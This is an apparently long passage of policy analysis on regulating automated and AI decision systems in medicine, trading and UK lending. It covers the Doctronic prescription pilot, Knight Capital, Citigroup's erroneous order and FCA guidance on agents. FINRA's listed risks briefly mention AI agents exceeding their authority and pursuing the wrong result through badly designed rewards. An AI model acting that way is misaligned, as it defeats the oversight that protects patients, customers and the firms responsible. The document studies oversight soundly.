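12 × 5 × 15 minutes = 15 hours

The oncologist will not do this. Reading one-minute summaries would take an hour in total, which is possible. The revised guidance also advises companies to avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first. That may well lead to more checking, although the doctor then depends on whoever wrote the summaries. Experiments in which radiologists and doctors followed wrong advice also suggest that having the evidence on screen isn't enough.

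Still, it is useful for people to be able to review the basis for the software's advice, even if few doctors do so for each patient. A hospital could have one specialist read the studies before anyone uses the software, much as banks validate a credit score, and outside researchers could read them too.

A clinician's ability to check the software's advice is a weak guarantee that the advice is accurate. A company can sell exempt software without proving its accuracy to the FDA, so if neither the doctor nor the hospital checks it, it is possible that nobody has.

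### An eye test that no specialist reads

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. Primary care doctors usually can't grade a photograph of a retina, so the FDA looked at the system's measured accuracy instead of relying on the doctor to catch mistakes.

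The main trial, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course. Specialists at an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers compared those grades with the software's results for the 819 people with complete data.

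The researchers had set the pass marks in advance. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, had to exceed 85% and reached 87.2%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, had to exceed 82.5% and reached 90.7%.

If a clinic tests 1,000 people and 100 of them have the disease, these rates give:

detected = 100 × 0.872 ≈ 87

missed = 100 − 87 = 13

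false alarms = 900 × 0.093 ≈ 84

About half of the people the clinic refers to a specialist would not have the disease and would go to an appointment they didn't need. The 13 people the system misses face a greater risk, because people who test negative are advised to come back in 12 months.

The FDA later cleared two competing systems for diabetic eye disease, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Since 2021, American clinics have had a billing code for this kind of eye test. The company behind IDx-DR took out malpractice insurance and accepted liability for the system's errors. That liability would otherwise have fallen on doctors who couldn't check the system's output.

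These systems analyse photographs, report a result and stop, so none of them is an agent. This lets researchers compare each result with a specialist's reading.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The health technology company Doctronic has built an agent that renews prescriptions. Utah let the company test it under a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which the state temporarily waives certain laws. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The agreement ran for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

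The agent checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and looks up the latest prescription in a national database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

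The pilot covers 192 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The list includes vitamins and ibuprofen, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, where a mistake can lead to serious bleeding or a stroke.

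#### How oversight loosens

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

These phases move the doctor from the loop in Phase 1 to something closer to an auditor in Phase 3.

Medical Economics (2026) reports a stricter version, with 250 reviews in each class of drug. If 250 patients were instead spread over all 192 drugs, there would be about 1.3 patients per drug, and some of the rarer drugs might not come up at all before the doctors stop approving renewals in advance.

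If doctors found no dangerous mistake in the 1,250 renewals of the first two phases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400. At 10,000 renewals a month, that rate would produce about 24 dangerous renewals a month. A 5–10% sample, reviewed after the patients had received the drugs, would include one or two of them on average.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no numerical pass marks for the benchmarks it lists. Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, does. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

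Agreement is a flawed measure of safety, though, because careless review would help the system pass. A doctor who approves everything without reading it produces 100% agreement. The figure would be much more informative if doctors made their own decision before seeing the AI's.

#### Who is liable

Doctronic is responsible for running and monitoring the system, and harmed patients can still sue. The company must also cover claims against the state agencies that signed the agreement.

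Some prescriptions may carry the name of a doctor who has had no contact with the patient. Utah agreed not to discipline doctors for relying on the AI if their only role is to be the named prescriber. This protects their licences but doesn't stop a patient from suing them. The pilot includes malpractice cover for the AI's decisions, but the law on sharing liability between an AI system and clinicians isn't settled, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*.

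#### Objections and early results

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight, and that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The advocacy group Public Citizen supported them.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the pilot was safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That was a reasonable answer about Phase 1, but the board's main worry was about what would happen once doctors stopped reviewing every renewal. The officials also wrote that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the data.

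Another dispute is about what information the agent has. A patient may not remember a recent kidney test result that shows a drug is unsafe for them. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and compared the agent's information with what doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

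After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they deliberately attacked the system. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience, round-the-clock access and support for several languages.

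The lack of incidents is encouraging, but it reflects the combined performance of the AI and the doctors. Doctronic had earlier compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases and found that their treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time. That study tested a different task, and the company's own staff took part in it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July doctors were still reviewing every order and the company expected to move to full automation soon. The five-member board overseeing the programme included no doctors. Experts told the newspaper that they didn't oppose AI prescribing but wanted it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

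### Denials that only a clinician may make

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI system deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A doctor or another qualified health professional has to make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers have more room to automate approvals.

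A similar rule for the loan in version B would let the agent approve applicants but require it to send every refusal to an underwriter. This would protect applicants but not protect the bank from bad loans. The rule would make less sense for prescriptions, because a patient the AI wrongly refuses can still see a doctor, while a drug it wrongly approves may cause harm before anyone checks the decision.

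Reserving a decision for a doctor doesn't guarantee that the doctor considers it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process didn't deny anyone care because it concerned payment after treatment.

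Under Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, the insurer's medical director must review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. To know whether this happens, a regulator would still need records of how long the reviews took and how often the director disagreed with the recommendation.

### Whether an agent could meet the fourth criterion

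The FDA's guidance on decision support doesn't mention agents, and it mentions AI only as one technique that a developer might describe. The FDA considers how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can review the advice. In December 2025, the agency announced AI agents for its own staff, but the announcement set no rules for medical products.

The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA's position matters because Utah can waive only its own laws, and the agreement leaves federal law in force. But other companies can't tell from a decision not to intervene in one pilot whether their own agents are devices.

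An agent could probably meet the fourth criterion if it only gives advice. Suppose it searches a patient's records, looks up the relevant studies and gives the doctor a ranked list of treatments with the evidence attached. Taking 40 steps to produce the list wouldn't disqualify the agent. But the company would have to show the doctor the agent's choices, including which records it didn't open, because a doctor can't review the basis for the advice if the agent left out an allergy without disclosing it.

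An agent that sends prescriptions itself can't meet the criterion as ordinarily understood, because the clinician has no recommendation to review before the decision takes effect. Reading a log the next day is too late. The FDA can also assess each function of a product separately, so an agent's record search might be exempt while its prescription renewal function counts as a device.

IDx-DR is the better precedent for such an agent. Independent doctors could assess the same patients with full records and without seeing the agent's answer, and the company could set the pass marks before the trial. Renewing a prescription is a narrow enough task for this to be practical. An agent that handled everything from diagnosis to follow-up would be much harder to test, because its later steps would depend on its earlier ones and more than one course of treatment would often be acceptable.

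## Automated trading: hard limits in place of case-by-case review

A person can't review each stock order when a computer sends more than a thousand a second. For well over a decade, securities regulators have let such software trade without approval of each order, as long as the firm sets limits that the software can't exceed. The rules apply whether or not the software uses AI, and the best-known failure involved ordinary code.

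### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

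The fault was in a program that took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges.

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using an old function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter had told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was filled.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.
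3. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. No second person checked the work.
4. On August 1, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff generally didn't read messages of this type.
5. After the opening, customers' orders turned on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept buying and selling shares for orders that were already complete.
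6. While trading continued, Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

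Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, which didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

At that average pace, the account would have passed its cap in under a second, too fast for any supervisor to react. An automatic stop could have reacted in time, and would have cut the time to detection in the loss formula used earlier for agents from 45 minutes to about a second.

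Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its losses. The case was the first enforcement action under the SEC's market access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

### What the rules require

The SEC adopted that rule, known as Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including when customers direct their own trading through the broker's connection. The broker needs controls that block an order before it leaves if the order:

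- would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit
- is outside set ranges for price or size
- looks like a duplicate

The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC found was an unintentional drafting error. The rule was written to prevent failures like Knight's, and it had already applied to the firm since 2011.

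The EU's rules go into more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers the whole life of a trading algorithm:

| Stage | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before release | Test the algorithm away from live markets, set limits on its orders and positions, and have a person chosen by senior management authorise it |
| Before each order leaves | Block orders with an unusual price, value or volume, and switch a strategy off after a set number of repeats until a designated employee turns it back on |
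| During trading | Have both the trader and independent risk staff monitor it, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange |
| Every year | Validate the systems and test them at twice the busiest volumes of the past six months |

The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. It must also record who made and who approved every material change to the software. It remains fully responsible even if it buys the software from a supplier.

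The European Commission exempted from the testing requirements algorithms that only decide what to buy or sell and leave people to carry out the trades by hand, because they have less potential to disrupt the market. This distinction is close to the one between versions A and B of the loan, and lawmakers drew it years before brokers had AI agents. The exemption is based on the algorithms' effect on the market, so it is not evidence that the people carrying out the trades would notice a bad recommendation.

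### One order through the checks

Suppose an algorithm is meant to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each, an order worth $500,000. The firm has set four limits, and the table compares the intended order with three mistakes.

| Limit | Intended order | Two extra zeros | Same order sent endlessly | Wrong company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within 5% of the market | Passes | Passes | Each order passes | Passes |
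| At most $2 million per order | Passes | Blocked at $50 million | Each order passes | Passes |
| At most 20 repeats | Passes | Already blocked | Stopped at $10 million | Passes |
| At most $15 million in total | Passes | Already blocked | Already stopped | Passes |

A firm needs more than one limit because a program can send the same order endlessly, and each order looks normal on its own. If the program sends ten orders a second, the limit on repeats stops it after two seconds, before the EU's five-second deadline for an alert.

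By the time a trader presses the emergency button, 14 of the 20 orders may have gone through. The button cancels the other six, but the firm still owns 140,000 shares, worth $7 million, that it has to sell.

None of the limits detects the last mistake, an order for the wrong company, because its price and size are normal. The limits only restrict how much the firm can lose on it.

### A trader and 711 warnings

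The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial markets, describes an order that a person reviewed at Citigroup in London. On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion.

The trader entered 58 million as the number of units, each worth about $7,700, instead of as the order's total value. When the trader checked the value on the screen, the field showed −58,000,000, as the trader expected, because a data feed was unavailable and the software had used a price of −1. Other fields displayed the true total.

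A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, counted 65 hard blocks, which a trader can't override, in its *Final Notice* (2024). The rest were soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss, and the trader dismissed them all without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total value would have been the most useful, but it showed only that the value couldn't be found.

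One more box appeared, showing the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

| Control | Value of orders it stopped |
|---|---|
| Soft warnings | None |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | $248 billion |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion |

The trading algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, which also limited the damage. The trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after it started. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and several European share indices had fallen sharply for a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after discounts for settling.

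The trader trusted a wrong number on the screen, a small case of automation bias, and dismissed hundreds of correct warnings. All 711 warnings appeared in one pop-up, so a single click dismissed them.

The hard blocks had gaps too. Citigroup's New York desk blocked any basket worth more than $4 billion, which would have stopped the whole order, but the London desk had no such block. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by more than a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and hadn't reviewed it since. The PRA also found that the bank had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them.

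Even the New York limit would not have blocked smaller mistakes. A basket of $580 million, ten times the intended size, is far below $4 billion, and its total would have set off only a soft warning. A firm has to set a hard limit above its largest legitimate trade, so it still depends on people to notice errors below that level.

The trader eventually cancelled the order, without help from the staff whose job was to catch such errors. A desk covering for absent colleagues failed to escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and a second team emailed that desk 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader had clicked past hundreds of warnings but noticed the error when a risk report showed a position of minus $800 million instead of the expected plus $1 billion or so. Someone supervising an agent might likewise do better with one total to compare with the expected figure than with a list of every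 alert.

### FINRA's advice on agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. It first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published on December 9, 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

The report's section on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, lists these risks:

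- agents acting without human approval
- agents exceeding the authority that the user gave them or meant to give them
- chains of reasoning that nobody can trace afterwards
- misuse or disclosure of sensitive data
- general-purpose agents that lack specialist knowledge
- badly designed rewards that lead an agent to pursue the wrong result
- the usual problems of generative AI, such as bias and invented facts

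FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to put a human in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. It set no limits or deadlines like those in the EU's trading rules. Its existing rules, including the duty to have a reasonable system of supervision, apply whatever technology a firm uses.

In January 2026, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described six types of agent that brokers were starting to explore. One type analyses markets, devises trading strategies and carries out the trades. Ruppert wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. That is a real weakness, but tacit knowledge doesn't always prevent mistakes. The trader in London clicked "OK" on a $196 billion sale that any trader would know was absurd.

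FINRA's next annual report, published on December 7, 2026, was more specific. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, lists the suggested safeguards as narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, double the share a year earlier.

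The last of those safeguards is stricter than the rules for conventional trading software, which may trade as long as it stays within its limits. If a bank followed the same advice for version B of the loan, the agent could prepare a payout but not make it.

Some brokers now let customers connect their own AI agents. Robinhood has allowed this since May 27, 2026, and describes the agents as third-party tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC in June to ask how it would police such trading.

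The broker that sends an agent's order to the exchange must still apply the limits in Rule 15c3-5. But those limits wouldn't stop an agent from losing a customer's savings through a series of small, valid trades. The lawmakers also worry that agents trained on similar data could all make the same trade. If 50,000 agents each sold $4,000 of one stock, they would sell $200 million of it in total, and a limit on the size of a single order wouldn't stop them.

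### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

An order to trade shares has only a few parts, mainly the stock, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and the price. A firm can set limits on the quantity and price without understanding why the algorithm chose them.

The payout at step 6 of version B is similar. It has an amount, a recipient and a time, so the bank can cap the total for each customer, as brokers must under Rule 15c3-5.

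A limit on the hourly total would help less. Suppose the agent normally handles 200 applications an hour and approves 140 of them for $20,000 each.

normal payouts = 140 × $20,000 = $2.8 million an hour

if it approves everyone = 200 × $20,000 = $4 million an hour

With a cap of $3.5 million an hour, the bank would stop the second case after about 52 minutes. But if the agent misread the bank statements and approved the wrong 140 people, the total would still be $2.8 million and the cap wouldn't stop it, just as a limit on order size doesn't stop an order for the wrong company if the size is within the limit.

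The agent's other actions are harder to limit because their size is a poor guide to the harm they do. A refusal has no sum of money to cap. The bank could cap the number of refusals per hour, but this would catch only an agent that refuses everyone, not one that refuses the wrong 60 people. A message that reveals another customer's bank balance may be no longer than one that asks for a payslip. In programming, one short command can delete a database, while a thousand edits to a draft may do no harm.

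Trading mistakes are also easier to fix with money. Knight could close its unwanted positions at a loss, but a bank whose agent has sent a customer's private data to a stranger can't pay to undo the disclosure.

The practice of testing trading algorithms before release applies only partly to AI agents, because a supplier may update an agent's model after the tests. The EU's trading rules would treat a substantial update as a new release, which a designated person has to authorise. A bank could do the same with an agent only if the supplier let it keep the old model until the new one passed its tests.

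When a numerical limit can't control an action, the bank can remove the agent's access to it or have a person decide. The bank can remove access to payments because other software can make them, but an agent that can't approve or refuse a loan at step 4 is no longer version B.

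## UK regulators: existing duties applied to agents

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which fined Citigroup over its $444 billion order, doesn't intend to set limits for AI agents like those for trading algorithms. The FCA tells firms on its website that it does "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI", because it thinks its existing frameworks already reduce many of the risks. A British bank that runs version B of the loan therefore has much the same duties under financial regulation as one that runs version A, but may find it harder to prove that it met them.

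The FCA's reason is that the technology is changing quickly. American bank regulators gave the same reason for leaving agents out of their model guidance, but that guidance describes techniques, such as back-testing, that don't suit agents. The FCA's broadest duties concern results, such as good outcomes for customers, so they apply regardless of what produced the result.

### Answering for an agent as for an employee

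Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system in the UK, because it isn't a legal person. If an agent harms someone, a company or a human being is legally responsible.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance on AI agents on 9 March 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF’s quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). The CMA says a business is responsible for what its agent does, just as it is for what its staff do. If the agent in version B wrongly told 5,000 applicants that they could repay early for free, the bank would be responsible, even if a supplier had built the agent. A Canadian tribunal took the same view in 2024. Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund, but the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

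Agents are less comparable to staff in the scale of their errors, because one agent can misinform every applicant before anyone notices. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* explains that the CMA expects businesses to have people regularly review how their agents handle prices, refunds and complaints, and to correct an agent promptly when it breaks the law. Prompt correction matters most when the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

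### The joint statement and the letter to ministers

The CMA and the FCA work with the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). One agent can concern all four. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a DRCF paper from March 2026, gives the example of a retail assistant. Version B would concern at least three of them, because it reads personal data, lends money and makes statements to consumers.

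On 30 October 2026 the four regulators published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which work for a consumer instead of a company. The applicant in the loan example might use one to find a lender and fill in the form. According to Loosemore's summary in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), the law still applies to agents, and especially to the companies that offer them to consumers. On that view an agent's autonomy is no defence, a point the Information Commissioner's staff had already made to developers.

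The regulators followed this with a letter to the Chancellor and other ministers on 16 November, published the same day (DRCF, 2026), that also set out what they expect of firms launching personal agents. They want firms to talk to them early, and complained that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Late engagement is a weak point of relying on existing duties, because a company doesn't need approval for an agent as such. Unless the agent does something that requires a licence, regulators may first hear about it when the public does.

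Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, thinks the regulators have done better than the government. The regulators focus mainly on consumers, and he knows of no senior figure in government who has set out how public services will deal with agents acting for citizens.

### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, a senior official at the regulator, to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, drew on 140 written submissions. Its main finding is that AI matters more to regulators when it moves "from supporting action to taking action". How much more depends on the system's permissions, its freedom to make decisions and the points at which a person must sign off.

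More than half of the firms in a 2026 industry survey were testing or using agents, mostly for limited tasks and with human oversight. One in five UK adults was open to letting AI make decisions for them. Mills expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous.

Mills used Feng and colleagues' five user roles, which range from operator to observer, to find out where existing rules would come under strain.

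| Existing rules | Work well when the human is | First clear pressure when the human is |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers' accountability | Operator, collaborator or consultant | Observer |
| Consumer Duty | Operator, collaborator or consultant | Observer |
| Line between financial advice and guidance | Operator or collaborator | Approver |
| Perimeter (which activities need FCA permission) | Operator | Consultant |
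| Operational resilience | At no level without added complexity | Approver |

These judgements are based on consultation, not on tests of agents. They suggest that the first two sets of rules suit version A and are hardest to apply in version B, where the human at most observes.

The middle level is less clear than it looks in the table. Mills describes it in one place as "AI leads, human gives guidance" and in another as "AI recommends, human decides". The first description fits an agent that asks how to treat freelance income and then continues by itself, which is already much of the way to version B. The second fits an underwriter who reads a score, and it is easy to accept that accountability works well there.

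Mills made seven recommendations:

1. Review the perimeter, including how people use general-purpose chatbots to manage money.
2. Coordinate more closely with other authorities, and plan for AI incidents that hit many firms at once.
3. Track how far firms move towards the approver and observer roles, and clarify how existing duties apply there.
4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that the regulator can assess AI models itself.
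5. Lead work on a framework for agents in finance, covering their identity, their authority to act and who is liable.
6. Build AI tools that help supervisors spot patterns across firms, with people still deciding when to intervene.
7. Develop a trusted AI service, run in the public interest, to help people with their finances.

Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) describes Mills's recommendation as adapting the existing framework. Mills didn't propose a law on AI or a new category for agents. The recommendations don't bind the FCA, whose board and executives decide what to adopt.

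### What the FCA expects of firms

The FCA published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. According to the fullest account, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they build it or buy it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

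The last point is demanding for version B because a bank can't manage a risk in real time if its only control is a monthly audit. It would need something like a hold on payments or an automatic limit.

Firms also have to prepare for customers who send agents of their own. The FCA wants a bank to work out:

- how it will know that it is dealing with an agent
- what the customer has consented to, and what the agent is allowed to do
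- how the customer gets help if something goes wrong
- whether to accept payments that an agent orders, or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls
- what liability it takes on by accepting them

In the loan example, the applicant's agent might accept a contract at 9% interest when the applicant had set a limit of 7%. The bank can't see that instruction. If it can't tell who would bear the loss, it will probably ask the applicant to confirm each step in person, according to Freshfields' account of the Mills Review. That protects the applicant but removes most of the reason for using an agent. Mills would prefer a mandate that the bank can verify, with a scope, limits and a way to revoke it. A 7% limit in such a mandate would have stopped the contract.

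### Senior managers and the two versions

Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank makes named people responsible for its main areas of business, and a formal document sets out each person's responsibilities. To punish one of them over a breach by the bank, a regulator has to establish that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the area where the breach happened, and that the manager didn't take the steps someone in the job could reasonably be expected to take.

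Buying technology from a supplier doesn't remove this responsibility. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. He had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed a supplier properly before a disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018.

In version A, the head of lending can point to familiar evidence, such as the model's validation report, the underwriters' training, the limits on what each may approve and the record of their overrides. In version B, the agent's six steps may cross the areas of several managers, with one responsible for lending, another for technology and perhaps a third for models. If the agent pays the wrong person, each can argue that the fault lay in someone else's area. The bank can avoid this by making one manager responsible for the whole process. The OCC's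 framework also includes an accountable executive, but in the UK that person could face a fine.

### The Consumer Duty and the two versions

The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and help them pursue their financial objectives. Like the senior managers' rules, the duty applies whether or not a person made the decision.

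For version A, this means, among other things, that the bank shouldn't use a score built on salaried workers to judge freelancers without checking that it works for them. For version B, the bank has to check that too, along with the agent's income calculations, messages and contracts. It also has to give applicants a way to reach someone who can correct a mistake, since they have no underwriter to call.

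The bank must also compare results across groups of customers. Suppose version B refuses 45% of freelancers and 30% of salaried applicants. The gap isn't necessarily a breach, because freelancers may carry more risk. But if underwriters reassess 200 of the refused freelancers from the original documents and would have approved 50, a quarter of those refusals look doubtful, and the bank can no longer call the problem unforeseeable.

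A duty about outcomes works better here than a requirement for human approval, because a bank could have an employee sign every refusal and still breach the Duty if freelancers kept losing loans they could afford. But customers can't sue a firm for breaching it. They can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service if they realise that something went wrong.

Mills expects the Duty to be hardest to apply where an agent acts continuously. If an agent moves a customer's savings between accounts every day for a year, the customer's single consent in January is little evidence that they understood the move the agent made in October.

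### Model risk principles for scoring models

The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in force since May 2024, apply more directly to the scoring model. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. A bank should list its models, sort them into tiers by importance and complexity, and have people who didn't build them test them. It should also make one senior manager responsible for the whole framework, so the personal accountability described above extends to the testing of the 6% estimate.

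The principles apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so many smaller lenders fall outside them. They set supervisory expectations rather than detailed rules.

The PRA defines a model more broadly than the US guidance of April 2026, which covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates. The PRA also includes methods with qualitative outputs. A decision to approve or refuse is a qualitative output, so a British supervisor has a better argument for treating the agent's work at step 4 as the work of a model. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying its principles to complex decision rules that fall short of being models. The payout at step 6 is harder to bring under the principles, because validators test whether an output is right, and a payment also raises the question of who gave the software access to the money.

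Mills thinks testing a model once before use won't be enough for general-purpose AI that changes afterwards, and wants the FCA and the PRA to support better methods. For now, a bank with version B has sound guidance on the score but has to adapt it for everything else.

### The case for existing duties

The main advantage of the UK approach is that the duties already apply. The EU wrote specific rules for high-risk AI but postponed the ones for credit scoring until December 2027. A British bank that launches version B today is accountable for it under the Consumer Duty. The FCA can also publish new expectations in months because it doesn't need Parliament to change the law.

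The duties also apply regardless of the technology used. The bank is responsible for the result however a supplier labels its product, so the supplier gains nothing by relabelling it. Firms told the DRCF that they preferred duties that reflect what a system does and how much autonomy it has in a particular setting, and that they didn't want regulators to sort products into agentic and non-agentic.

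Firms would bear the cost of new rules, so their support for the approach is not strong evidence that it protects customers. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, argued against adding regulation or guidance prematurely. Members of another industry group wanted "targeted clarity" on the existing frameworks, according to TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*. These requests are in some tension, because if the FCA specified exactly what a firm must do to avoid criticism, the result would be very close to a rule.

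### Reasonable steps when nobody saw the action

The most serious objection is that if version B pays out a loan that no person looked at, it isn't obvious what the responsible senior manager should have done.

The head of lending at a large bank doesn't see individual loans in version A either, and the law has always judged such managers by how they set up and supervised the work. But banks and regulators have decades of experience with what good supervision of underwriters looks like, and hardly any with good supervision of agents.

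Suppose the agent handles 32,000 applications a month and mishandles 0.5% of them, or 160. The manager has staff review a random sample of 300 files each month, which would contain 1.5 of the mistakes on average. The chance that it contains none is

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

So the manager would get a clean report about one month in five while 160 applicants a month received the wrong treatment. A regulator looking back might think 300 files was too few, or that the manager should have chosen risky files instead of random ones, but the manager had no standard to consult beforehand.

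Mills accepts that, without guidance, autonomous systems could do things that no one can fully control or answer for. Better testing tools and less opaque models might reduce that risk. According to Freshfields, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers. Law firms, including A&O Shearman in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, also expected some clarification.

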